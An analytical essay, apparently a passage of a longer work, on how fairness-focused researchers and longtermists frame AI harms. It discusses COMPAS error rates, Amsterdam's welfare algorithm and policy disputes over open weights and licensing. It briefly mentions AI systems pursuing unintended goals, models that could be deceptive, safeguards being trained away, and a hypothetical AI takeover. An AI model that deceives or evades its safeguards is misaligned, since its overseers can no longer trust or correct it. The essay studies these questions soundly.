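The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put these questions ahead of forecasts. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast episode about their book *The AI Con*, Hanna recalls a US Senate forum in late 2023 where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked participants for their "P(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Hanna calls this the wrong question and lists harms that were already happening, such as fake pornography of real adults and children, and automated targeting in Gaza. Bender objects to descriptions of AI that leave out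 the people responsible. For example, people say that AI needs a lot of data, when in fact companies collect data because they want to build a product.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR after losing her job at Google, asks who gains from AI. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published ahead of the 2026 AI Impact Summit in India, she describes small organisations that build language tools for Ethiopia and Ghana. After Meta announced a single model that would translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told some of these organisations to close, saying Facebook had solved the problem. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, refused to license its language data to an American company because its work had to serve Māori people first. Gebru is repeating what her collaborators told her, so her account doesn't show how common such pressure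 from investors is. But error rates would not measure the harm she describes, because a model might translate a language well while the people who speak it lose any say over it.

### Why a larger total doesn't settle the matter

By Bostrom's calculation, a tiny reduction in existential risk can outweigh millions of lives, so it could justify almost any harm to people today. According to Time's profile of Gebru, she and Torres object to this reasoning. They argue that some people trying to build artificial general intelligence hold ideologies that lead them to tolerate almost any means, including poverty and rampant inequality, if a good end becomes slightly more likely.

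On the alternative view, someone whom an institution has wronged has a claim against it that benefits to other people don't cancel. Russell complained that Michigan had accused him of something he hadn't done. The state couldn't have answered him by showing that the software saved taxpayers more than he lost, because the savings went to other people. It owed him a correction, compensation and an explanation. John Rawls made the general point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he objected that utilitarianism treats a whole society like one person, who can sensibly accept a loss today for a bigger gain tomorrow.

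Taken strictly, this principle would forbid courts and welfare offices, since both will eventually wrong somebody. A more defensible version lets an institution impose some risk of error if the system works, no group bears far more than its share of the mistakes, and people can get mistakes corrected quickly. Gebru and Torres's accusation fits what the arithmetic would permit better than what longtermists generally recommend, and even Bostrom didn't treat his rule as absolute.

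### A problem with a responsible party

This school considers a problem well posed when it has a deployed system, an identified group, a documented harm, a responsible party and a remedy. One of Raji and colleagues' cases has all five. In 2011 Idaho tried to build a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them reported sudden, drastic cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state calculated the new limits and learned that the method was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it. The designers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense, and built the formula on the rest. Even the officials who heard appeals thought they had no authority to question the result.

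Nobody in Idaho had to define intelligence or guess what the formula was "trying" to do. A fairness-focused problem doesn't require a system with goals of its own, but it does require someone responsible who can provide a remedy, whereas a safety researcher can state a problem without naming anyone responsible. It also requires a harm that has already happened, which is a limitation because it excludes systems that nobody has built yet.

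Gebru adds that the system must have a well-defined task. With speech recognition, engineers know what the input and output should be and how they should correspond, so they can tell when the system fails. A chatbot accepts any input and can produce any output, and Gebru concludes that such a system is "never going to be safe". Her example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that both transcribes and translates. Older speech recognition made mistakes but didn't make up text. She says that doctors use Whisper for patient notes, and that it has invented whole passages, in one case turning a remark about a necklace into a killing with a "terror knife".

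"Never" is too strong, because people hire assistants and buy computers without defining every task in advance. They manage the risks by limiting what an assistant may do and checking important work. But Gebru is right that a test on a fixed set of tasks can't cover everything people will ask a general-purpose system to do.

### COMPAS and three ways of counting errors

Part of the school looks for measurable unfairness. The standard example is COMPAS, software that courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters tested the software by matching scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, with criminal records. Judges there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated scores of 5 and above as higher-risk and counted a new arrest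 within two years as reoffending.

Three measures matter here:

- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people labelled higher-risk among those who did not reoffend.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share labelled low-risk among those who did reoffend.
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share who reoffended among those labelled higher-risk.

The first two start from what people did and ask how the software had labelled them. Predictive value starts from the label and asks what people did. ProPublica's counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants give these results:

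| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica saw bias in the two middle rows, because the errors tended to count against black defendants and in favour of white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row. A higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing whatever the defendant's race, so a judge could read it the same way for everyone.

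ProPublica made a mistake with its data, but it didn't create the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset contained too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the base rates and predictive values in the table are too high, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly change.

### Why the error rates can't all match

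Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that no imperfect tool could deliver together. The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Take a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*, so that *pN* of them will reoffend. The tool correctly flags all of these except the ones it misses:

true positives = *pN* × (1 − FNR)

Predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones:

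false positives = *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

To get the false positive rate, divide by the number of people who won't reoffend, which is (1 − *p*)*N*:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a predictive value of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, and since 70% of flags are correct, it flags 500 people in all. The other 150 flags are wrong, so the false positive rate among the 500 people who won't reoffend is 30%. In the second group the base rate is 20%, so 200 people will reoffend. The tool flags 140 of them and 200 people in all, so 60 flags are wrong, and the false positive rate among the 800 people who won't reoffend is 7.5%.

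Someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the label is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. This disparity can arise even if the formula doesn't include race. If predictive values are equal and base rates differ, the false positive or false negative rates must also differ.

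But the difference in base rates explains only part of the gap in Broward County. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a far larger share of white reoffenders. The theorem makes some imbalance unavoidable, but how large it is and who bears it are still a choice.

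Chouldechova also worked out how unequal false positive rates could affect sentencing. Suppose a court gives defendants rated higher-risk the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who won't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two penalties. If the penalties were twelve months and two, the 21-point gap in ProPublica's data would give black defendants who won't reoffend about two months more, on average, than white defendants who won't. Where a high score brings extra help instead of punishment, the same gap could benefit the group with more false positives. For this reason, Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

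Her result applies to labels assigned by a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They imposed three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that in each group, about 30% of the people who receive a score of 30%, for example, reoffend. The second requires that people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who do.

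To see the conflict, call those two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

(1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different base rates, this can hold for both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the tool would have to predict everyone's future perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Since the proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, it also applies to a judge who estimates risks from experience.

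The proofs take the base rates as given, but many fairness researchers dispute those rates. Courts observe arrests rather than crimes, and arrests also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. If police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, the gap between 51% and 39% partly reflects policing, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that gap. The arrest data alone can't show how much of the gap comes from policing.

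### What happens around the score

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and workplaces, not of the software they use. They had worked on fair machine learning themselves, and they call most of the field's papers excellent on their own terms. But they criticise abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings, and identify five traps it leads to.

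Researchers fall into the framing trap when they test the score and forget that a judge makes the decision. A tool might wrongly flag 20% of harmless defendants in each of two groups. If the judge overrules half of the wrong flags in one group but only a quarter in the other, she will detain 10% of the harmless defendants in the first group and 15% in the second. The court is then unfair even though the score's error rates are equal.

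The ripple effect trap is to assume that the court will work as before once it has the tool. Judges may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or resent a private company's influence on their work. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven reasons for punishing people, including rehabilitation and retribution. A tool that scores only the risk of reoffending can lead the court to neglect the other reasons because nobody put a number on them.

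The formalism trap is to treat fairness as a formula. An American employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for a legitimate reason doesn't, although she loses her job either way. Legality therefore often depends on how someone reached a decision, which a table of outcomes can't show. The best-known number in American discrimination law is the guideline that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, but falling below it doesn't settle a case. The employer can reply that the hiring test is necessary for the job, and the applicant can answer that an equally good and less discriminatory test exists. People also change their minds about what is fair, and developers who fix one definition in code are taking a side in that debate without a public vote.

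The portability trap comes from wanting to reuse code. Software that strikes the right balance between two kinds of error in one setting can easily get it wrong in another. When a firm screens CVs, wrongly rejecting a good candidate ends her chances, while wrongly letting somebody through wastes only an interview. In a bail hearing, a harmless person wrongly judged dangerous stays in jail.

The last trap Selbst and colleagues describe is solutionism. Researchers who begin with a model can keep adding more of its surroundings, but they never get to ask whether anyone should have built it. Selbst and colleagues recommend strongly resisting any introduction of the technology where people disagree deeply about what is fair, or where the situation is too complex to model.

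These arguments rest on examples, so they don't show how often real projects fall into the traps. Not all of them count against measurement. The way to avoid the framing trap is to measure more, by also recording what judges do with the scores. Solutionism is a deeper objection to measurement, because no measurement of a tool can show that a court would be better off without one.

### Does it work at all?

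Selbst also co-wrote *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which criticizes both schools. In it, Raji and colleagues argue that critics of AI tend to believe vendors' claims about what the technology can do. They started with a public collection of more than 800 AI controversies and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed and someone had reported harm.

Some of the products attempted the impossible. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would detect criminality from a person's face, though there is no plausible connection between the two. Other products attempted tasks that are reasonable in principle but lacked the necessary data. To predict where crimes will happen, police would need accurate records of where past crimes happened, but they have only reports and arrests.

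Some products failed because of how people built or used them. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for cheating on 58,459 English tests that foreign students had taken in Britain. It classed 58% as invalid and 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results and did not at first seek an expert opinion, but it started cancelling visas anyway. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions, and 3,600 won. In one year, almost half of the Las Vegas police's face recognition searches used photographs classed as unsuitable, which made false matches much more likely.

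Sellers had also misled their customers. The start-up ScaleFactor advertised AI that would replace accountants, but dozens of accountants did most of the work. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California tested Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to people in police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of at least 95%. The ACLU had used the default setting, and Amazon itself had used thresholds of 80% or 85% when promoting the product to customers.

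This list doesn't show how many AI products fail, because journalists write about failures and rarely about software that works. Its examples show that an audit for fairness alone can miss the main defect. Auditors of hiring software usually check the 80% guideline but rarely check whether the scores predict who will do the job well, so software that chose candidates at random would pass.

Raji and colleagues criticised longtermists too. In June 2022, before ChatGPT, they called worries about losing control of an intelligent machine "extremely premature", arguing that such worries assume the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated goal. AI systems have become far more capable since then. The argument was also incomplete, because a system can fail to do what its makers wanted and still be competent at something else, as when the video game model ran skilfully past the coin. Longtermists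 worry about this kind of failure, which is also a failure of functionality.

The emphasis on functionality is a promising legal strategy because a court can test a company's claim about accuracy, whereas to decide whether a tool is fair, it must first choose between conflicting definitions. Under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. It can also act against unfair practices if they cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This second test requires the kind of weighing that the school resists on moral grounds. But a product that doesn't work has little or no benefit to weigh, so the moral argument and the legal test usually lead to the same conclusion about it.

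### Measuring a system or refusing it

Fairness-focused researchers also disagree among themselves about the use of numbers. Those in the metric strand want to find, publish and reduce disparities. Their best evidence comes from the school's own history. Courts used COMPAS for years, but the public argument about its errors began only when reporters counted them. Buolamwini and Gebru made bias in face analysis hard to deny by publishing error rates. Numbers also let people compare a tool with the human decisions it would replace, which may be worse.

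Researchers in the structural strand reply that a better score can make a bad institution more efficient. For example, a police force with perfectly accurate face recognition could track everyone equally well. These researchers want to know who ordered the system and whether the people subject to it could have refused. Birhane and colleagues' review of the field's conferences, in which they asked for more attention to the experience of affected people, belongs to this strand, as does most of Bender's recent work.

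Individual researchers don't always stay on one side. Gebru helped produce the best-known error rates in the field and now rejects the project of building one giant model for everything. Raji tested Amazon's software with Buolamwini in the months after the ACLU did, and she also thinks that fairness research often fails to ask first whether a system works.

### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam gave both strands close to a fair test. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, which MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports uncovered together. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful. Over six years, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that drew up risk profiles. Most of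 the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam's welfare department began work on its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. The system would screen each welfare application and select which ones to investigate, a job caseworkers did at the time. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection. Its team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The team chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age.

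The first version was nonetheless biased, though exactly how depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the same model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

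The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows but harder on Dutch applicants in the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data, and 47% of the Dutch, were labelled "investigation-worthy". Because these rates differed, Chouldechova's conflict was bound to appear. Caseworkers assigned the labels, and the city admitted that labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

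The city chose to equalise the second row, because an investigation without cause can be frightening and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. In training, its team gave less weight to past non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose files hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at almost equal rates. But the gap in the last row grew, and full-time parents, a group nobody had checked, fared worse than before.

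Then the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding real errors. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

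The impossibility theorems explain why fixing one row made another worse, but neither they nor Lighthouse Reports explain why the bias changed direction. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so a model with the wrong threshold would flag too many. That accounts for the extra investigations but not for who was investigated. Some of the reversal could be due to chance in a pilot of this size. The numbers are also somewhat uncertain, because privacy law required the city to run the journalists' tests itself, and it couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

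People who believe in metrics would approve of how Amsterdam handled Smart Check. The city chose a definition of fairness in advance, tested the system, found that it failed and shut it down before it was used more widely. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, is less happy about what followed, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The caseworkers had not been required to pass a similar test. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still claims that it treats groups more equally than the caseworkers do.

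The city also heard the structural objection before the pilot began. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, read the plans in 2021. It persuaded the city to drop some variables, then asked it to abandon the project. In March 2022, the council wrote that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a member, agreed that caseworkers discriminated too, and said the council had always told the city so. She and other advocates wanted less paperwork, more trust and help with the rising cost of living.

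The city had consulted the people affected and then overruled them, which is more awkward for the city than anything in the table. An appeals procedure probably wouldn't have changed their minds. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and left their basic objection unchanged.

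The council's position also has a weakness, since scrapping the software left the same applicants facing the same caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city and opposed Smart Check, suggested that an algorithm would be better used to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied for it. That system would also make mistakes, and the impossibility theorems would still apply, but a false positive would mean an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

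## The view that the two are one problem

Several writers deny that the two schools work on different problems, even though Amsterdam's officials could judge Smart Check without any opinion about superintelligence, and a researcher worried about it needn't know anything about welfare offices. These writers make four separate claims, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the rest. Some say that the line between near-term and long-term risks is confused. Some argue that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. Others want "AI safety" to mean preventing any harm from AI, and others think that the schools can support the same laws without agreeing on the reasons.

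### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Early attempts to reconcile the two sides mostly kept the terms "near-term" and "long-term" and looked for common ground. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum called the two sides presentists and futurists. He thought the more important division was between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake, and he found both kinds on both sides. He also noted that people often oppose racial bias in sentencing because they think every life counts equally. He found it ironic that futurists apply the same principle to future lives and then conclude that such bias is a minor issue. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that people were wrong to see the two sets of issues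 as disconnected.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, questioned the terms themselves. They found that writers used them inconsistently, sometimes within a single work. One guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions that the two terms mix together:

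- **Capabilities:** does the risk come from current systems or from much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it affect society immediately or far into the future?
- **Certainty:** how well do people understand it, and how much is speculation?
- **Extremity:** how large could the damage be?

Each is a matter of degree. They thought researchers might be neglecting some questions, including whether injustices caused by today's algorithms could make society unequal in ways that last very long and can't be reversed. The table compares that risk with two more familiar ones, the false fraud accusations in Michigan and a takeover by a superintelligent AI. The placements are rough, and several are debatable.

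| | False fraud accusations | Irreversible inequality | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current | Much more advanced |
| Impacts | Immediate | Generations or longer | Permanent |
| Certainty | Documented | Speculative | Speculative |
| Extremity | Severe for thousands of people | Whole societies | Everyone |

The false accusations and the takeover differ in every row, which explains why one pair of labels seemed good enough for so long. Irreversible inequality fits neither label, because it would come from software that courts and employers already use but could outlast everyone now alive. Researchers who care only about advanced AI would overlook it, as would those who study only harms that have already happened.

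Careless use of the terms has also led people to attack arguments their opponents hadn't made. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts didn't expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides actually disagreed about how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it yet.

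In a forum post, the longtermist MichaelA (2020), in *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, agreed that the dimensions were useful but doubted that anything belonged in the middle column of such a table. He took "very long-lasting" to mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years, and he couldn't see how today's algorithms would cause injustice that lasted that long. If Prunkl and Whittlestone meant decades, he added, that was not what concerned him most. He was open to changing his mind if somebody could explain how it might happen.

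His reply shows how the four dimensions can turn a quarrel about labels into the factual question of whether current systems can have effects that last for centuries. The dimensions can't settle how much weight each one should get, and Prunkl and Whittlestone don't claim they can. They suspect that the schools divide largely because the most extreme risks tend to be the least certain, and people differ in whether they'd rather work on the more extreme risks or the more certain ones.

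People's moral principles don't determine which problem they work on either. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that someone who puts the worst-off first would probably work on fairness. MichaelA answered that the same person might work on existential risk instead, for example if they count future people equally and think that some catastrophes would leave enormous numbers of them suffering under a lasting tyranny.

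### From many small harms to one catastrophe

After Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, he told CNN that his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites the interview as an example of separating the two kinds of concern, which she thinks is a mistake. She proposes the kind of mechanism that MichaelA couldn't see.

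Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The paperclip machine is the standard example. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where many emissions that hardly matter individually add up to a serious problem.

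She illustrates accumulative risk with an imaginary world in 2040. Criminals hack the connected devices that fill people's homes, at first to steal identities. They then link the hijacked devices into networks that can attack power grids and communications. Meanwhile, AI-generated fakes have made people doubt genuine documents and broadcasts, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made financial markets unstable. Society still functions, but it is less and less able to absorb a shock.

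The shock is an AI-driven attack on power grids on three continents at once:

1. Blackouts cut off essential services for billions of people.
2. Financial markets, which were already fragile, crash.
3. The crash leads to protests and riots, and years of disinformation make it harder for anyone to restore order.
4. AI systems fail in the confusion, including some that hospitals and communication networks depend on.
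5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In the paperclip story, people could prevent the disaster by not building one particular machine. In this one, removing any single system would leave most of the weakness in place, so a laboratory could test each of its models thoroughly and still miss the danger.

The chain is believable as far as the wars. Kasirzadeh has more trouble showing that the damage would be permanent, which it must be to count as existential. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as when a local outbreak of Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse might spread, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild, and most economies recovered from Covid within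 a few years.

Another part of her scenario could support this view better. By 2040, both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens through AI, and people censor themselves because somebody might be looking. A government with that much information could perhaps stay in power indefinitely. This would be one of the lasting states that Greaves and MacAskill worry about, and a country could reach it through a series of small decisions, without a blackout.

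Kasirzadeh acknowledges that some social risks have no existential implications. Her scenario includes discriminatory profiling, but the five steps would unfold in much the same way without it, because the damage comes mainly from cyberattacks, disinformation and economic instability. Her argument therefore connects existential risk with only some of the fairness-focused school's concerns. It leaves out several of the school's best-documented cases, such as people being wrongly denied apartments, which have no obvious link to a disaster like a power grid failure.

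Fairness researchers may not want the connection anyway. If Davone Jackson's lost home matters because such cases weaken society's resilience, it would matter less in a country resilient enough to cope. On the view that people have individual claims to fair treatment, the housing authority wronged him regardless of any wider effects.

Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely either path is. She writes that there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one, and leaves testing the idea to future simulations. She answers the objection that the model is too complicated to be useful by saying that the complexity is realistic and that regulators could watch for warning signs. But she also says researchers don't yet know which signs to watch for or where the dangerous thresholds are. Until they do, almost any bad news about AI could count as a step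 towards collapse. Her paper gives longtermists a good reason to study present harms, but no way to decide how much of their effort those harms deserve.

### Should "AI safety" cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition that counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The definition doesn't depend on present harms leading to anything worse. They ask which concept of AI safety would be most useful, and they judge each candidate by whether it explains what unites the field and whether it helps to reduce harm.

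Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their definition with two narrower ones. The first restricts AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems. They object that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such things, so a method that prevents one could well help to prevent the other. The second definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That would exclude Bostrom's arguments about what intelligent machines would want, which almost everyone regards as central to the field, because he didn't reach them by engineering.

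They imagine a research community that ranks projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and they expect it to reduce harm more than one that automatically puts catastrophes first or one that insists on engineering methods. They also describe how a narrow definition can keep people out. Two teams might run similar experiments on a current model, but only one says its results will help to control future systems. That team's paper counts as safety research and the other's doesn't, although they made the same contribution.

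Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences. They say that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that safety funders should consider proposals that never mention catastrophe, and that governments consulting experts on AI safety should also hear from people who study bias and privacy. These changes would give fairness researchers access to money and officials that longtermists have so far found easier to reach.

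But the definition doesn't cover everything that fairness-focused researchers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions about power and legitimacy aren't naturally questions about reducing harm, and that work on accountability aims mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Under their definition, preventing another false fraud accusation in Michigan would count as AI safety, but getting Brian Russell an explanation and compensation for the accusation against him mostly would not. The definition therefore covers work on measuring and reducing disparities better than work on who had the right to install the software.

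It also doesn't settle which work should take priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophes by saying that work on them would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect it wouldn't, but they offer no calculation. Greaves and MacAskill offer one, and even on their most cautious estimate of future lives, work on AI risk would do far more good than any audit of hiring software. A longtermist who accepts that calculation could adopt the broad definition and keep funding the same projects.

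Someone who counts only people alive today, or who denies that benefits to one person can make up for a wrong to another, would rank the projects differently. The definition leaves open whose harms count and how to add them up, so it can't be used to decide which ranking is right. The comparison of research communities has the same gap. A community that always picks the most effective projects will obviously reduce harm effectively, but its members would first have to agree on what "most effective" means, which is much of what the two schools disagree about.

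A broader name could still do some good, because a funder that rejected a fairness project would have to explain why, whereas now it can say that the project isn't safety research. But a shared name doesn't require everyone to work together on everything. Hospitals, for example, have good reasons to keep heart surgeons and dentists in different departments, though both practise medicine.

### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on the reasons

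Courts often decide cases without settling the deeper questions behind them. Three judges may disagree about whether prison exists to punish, to deter or to reform, and still agree that a particular sentence is too long. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose the same approach for AI policy. The two schools would work together on particular policies that both consider useful, each for its own reasons.

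This proposal requires less of people than the others, since nobody has to change their mind about the future, the meaning of "safety" or the importance of present harms. Baum had suggested something similar, and thought the best opportunities would require no sacrifice from either side. A small example came during the 2023 dispute, when Gebru and her co-authors rejected the reasoning of the letter calling for a pause but still supported its proposal to watermark synthetic media.

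Independent testing of AI systems before release looks like another measure both sides could support. A longtermist might support it because a company racing its competitors has reasons to ignore signs that its model is deceptive. A fairness researcher might support it because Idaho cut disabled people's benefits using a formula that no outsider had checked.

They would run into difficulties when somebody had to draft the law. The longtermist wants testers to examine a handful of the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and may want the results kept secret if they would help someone build a weapon. The fairness researcher wants tests of the much simpler software that courts and welfare offices use, and wants the results published so that people like the Idaho claimants can challenge them. A good law could include both kinds of test. But a regulator with enough staff for only one would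 have to choose, and the petition wouldn't help it decide because the signatories had agreed not to discuss their reasons.

Stix and Maas recognise that such agreements can be brittle, that they may be only a stopgap, and that people may settle for vague principles. Everyone can endorse "safe and fair AI", for example, because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular test, deadline or budget.

### Where the measures collide

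The two sides' reasons lead to opposite conclusions on some policy questions, such as whether companies should publish their models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run, study and adapt the model without the company's permission.

People who worry about the concentration of power have good reasons to want companies to publish their models' weights. The small African language organisations that Gebru describes could build on a published model and still control their own products. Researchers could look for bias without asking the company for access. A longtermist who expects models to become dangerous sees the same freedom as the problem, because users can train away a model's safeguards. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them, even if a dangerous ability is discovered a year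 later.

A possible compromise is to give approved researchers access to the weights without publishing them. That would satisfy someone who wanted openness for auditing, but not the language organisations, which would still need a large company's consent to build anything. Two people who both ask for "openness" may discover that they want different things only when they consider a compromise like this.

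People within each school also disagree about publishing models, as Bristow and colleagues observed. Published image models make it easier to produce fake pornography of real people, one of the present harms that Alex Hanna puts ahead of extinction. And a longtermist who fears that a dictator could monopolise superintelligence has a reason to want powerful models to be widely available.

Licensing raises a similar conflict. Some safety researchers have proposed that developers should need a licence to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power, an idea that Harding and Kirk-Giannini count as legitimate safety work even though it isn't engineering. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed creating an agency to license the most capable systems. From a longtermist point of view, licensing is attractive because a government can inspect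 five companies more easily than five thousand, and can stop a project before it goes wrong.

But a licence can protect the companies that already have one. If the required tests cost $10 million, a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI would spend 0.2% of that budget on them, while a non-profit with $4 million a year couldn't apply. The law might make powerful models safer, but it would leave a few large companies in charge of them, as the fairness-focused school has been warning.

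Lawmakers can spare small developers by setting the threshold high, which reduces the conflict between the two schools. But the licence would then address the longtermist school's concern but exempt most of the systems behind the harms that the fairness-focused school has documented. COMPAS, Michigan's fraud software and Smart Check would all fall far below any threshold that made sense for superintelligence.

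Kasirzadeh is more optimistic about combining measures. Against decisive risks she recommends central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring and emergency powers, much like the system for limiting nuclear weapons. Against accumulative risks she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She considers the two complementary, but central control could add to the accumulative risks. An authority able to monitor every large AI project in the world would need to know a great deal about who was using computers and for what, and it would probably work most closely with a few very large companies. Widespread surveillance and the concentration of AI in a handful of companies are among the things that weaken society in her scenario for 2040. Regulators would therefore need some estimate of both risks to know when stronger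 protection against a sudden catastrophe was worth making a gradual one more likely.

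## The same system stated as two different problems

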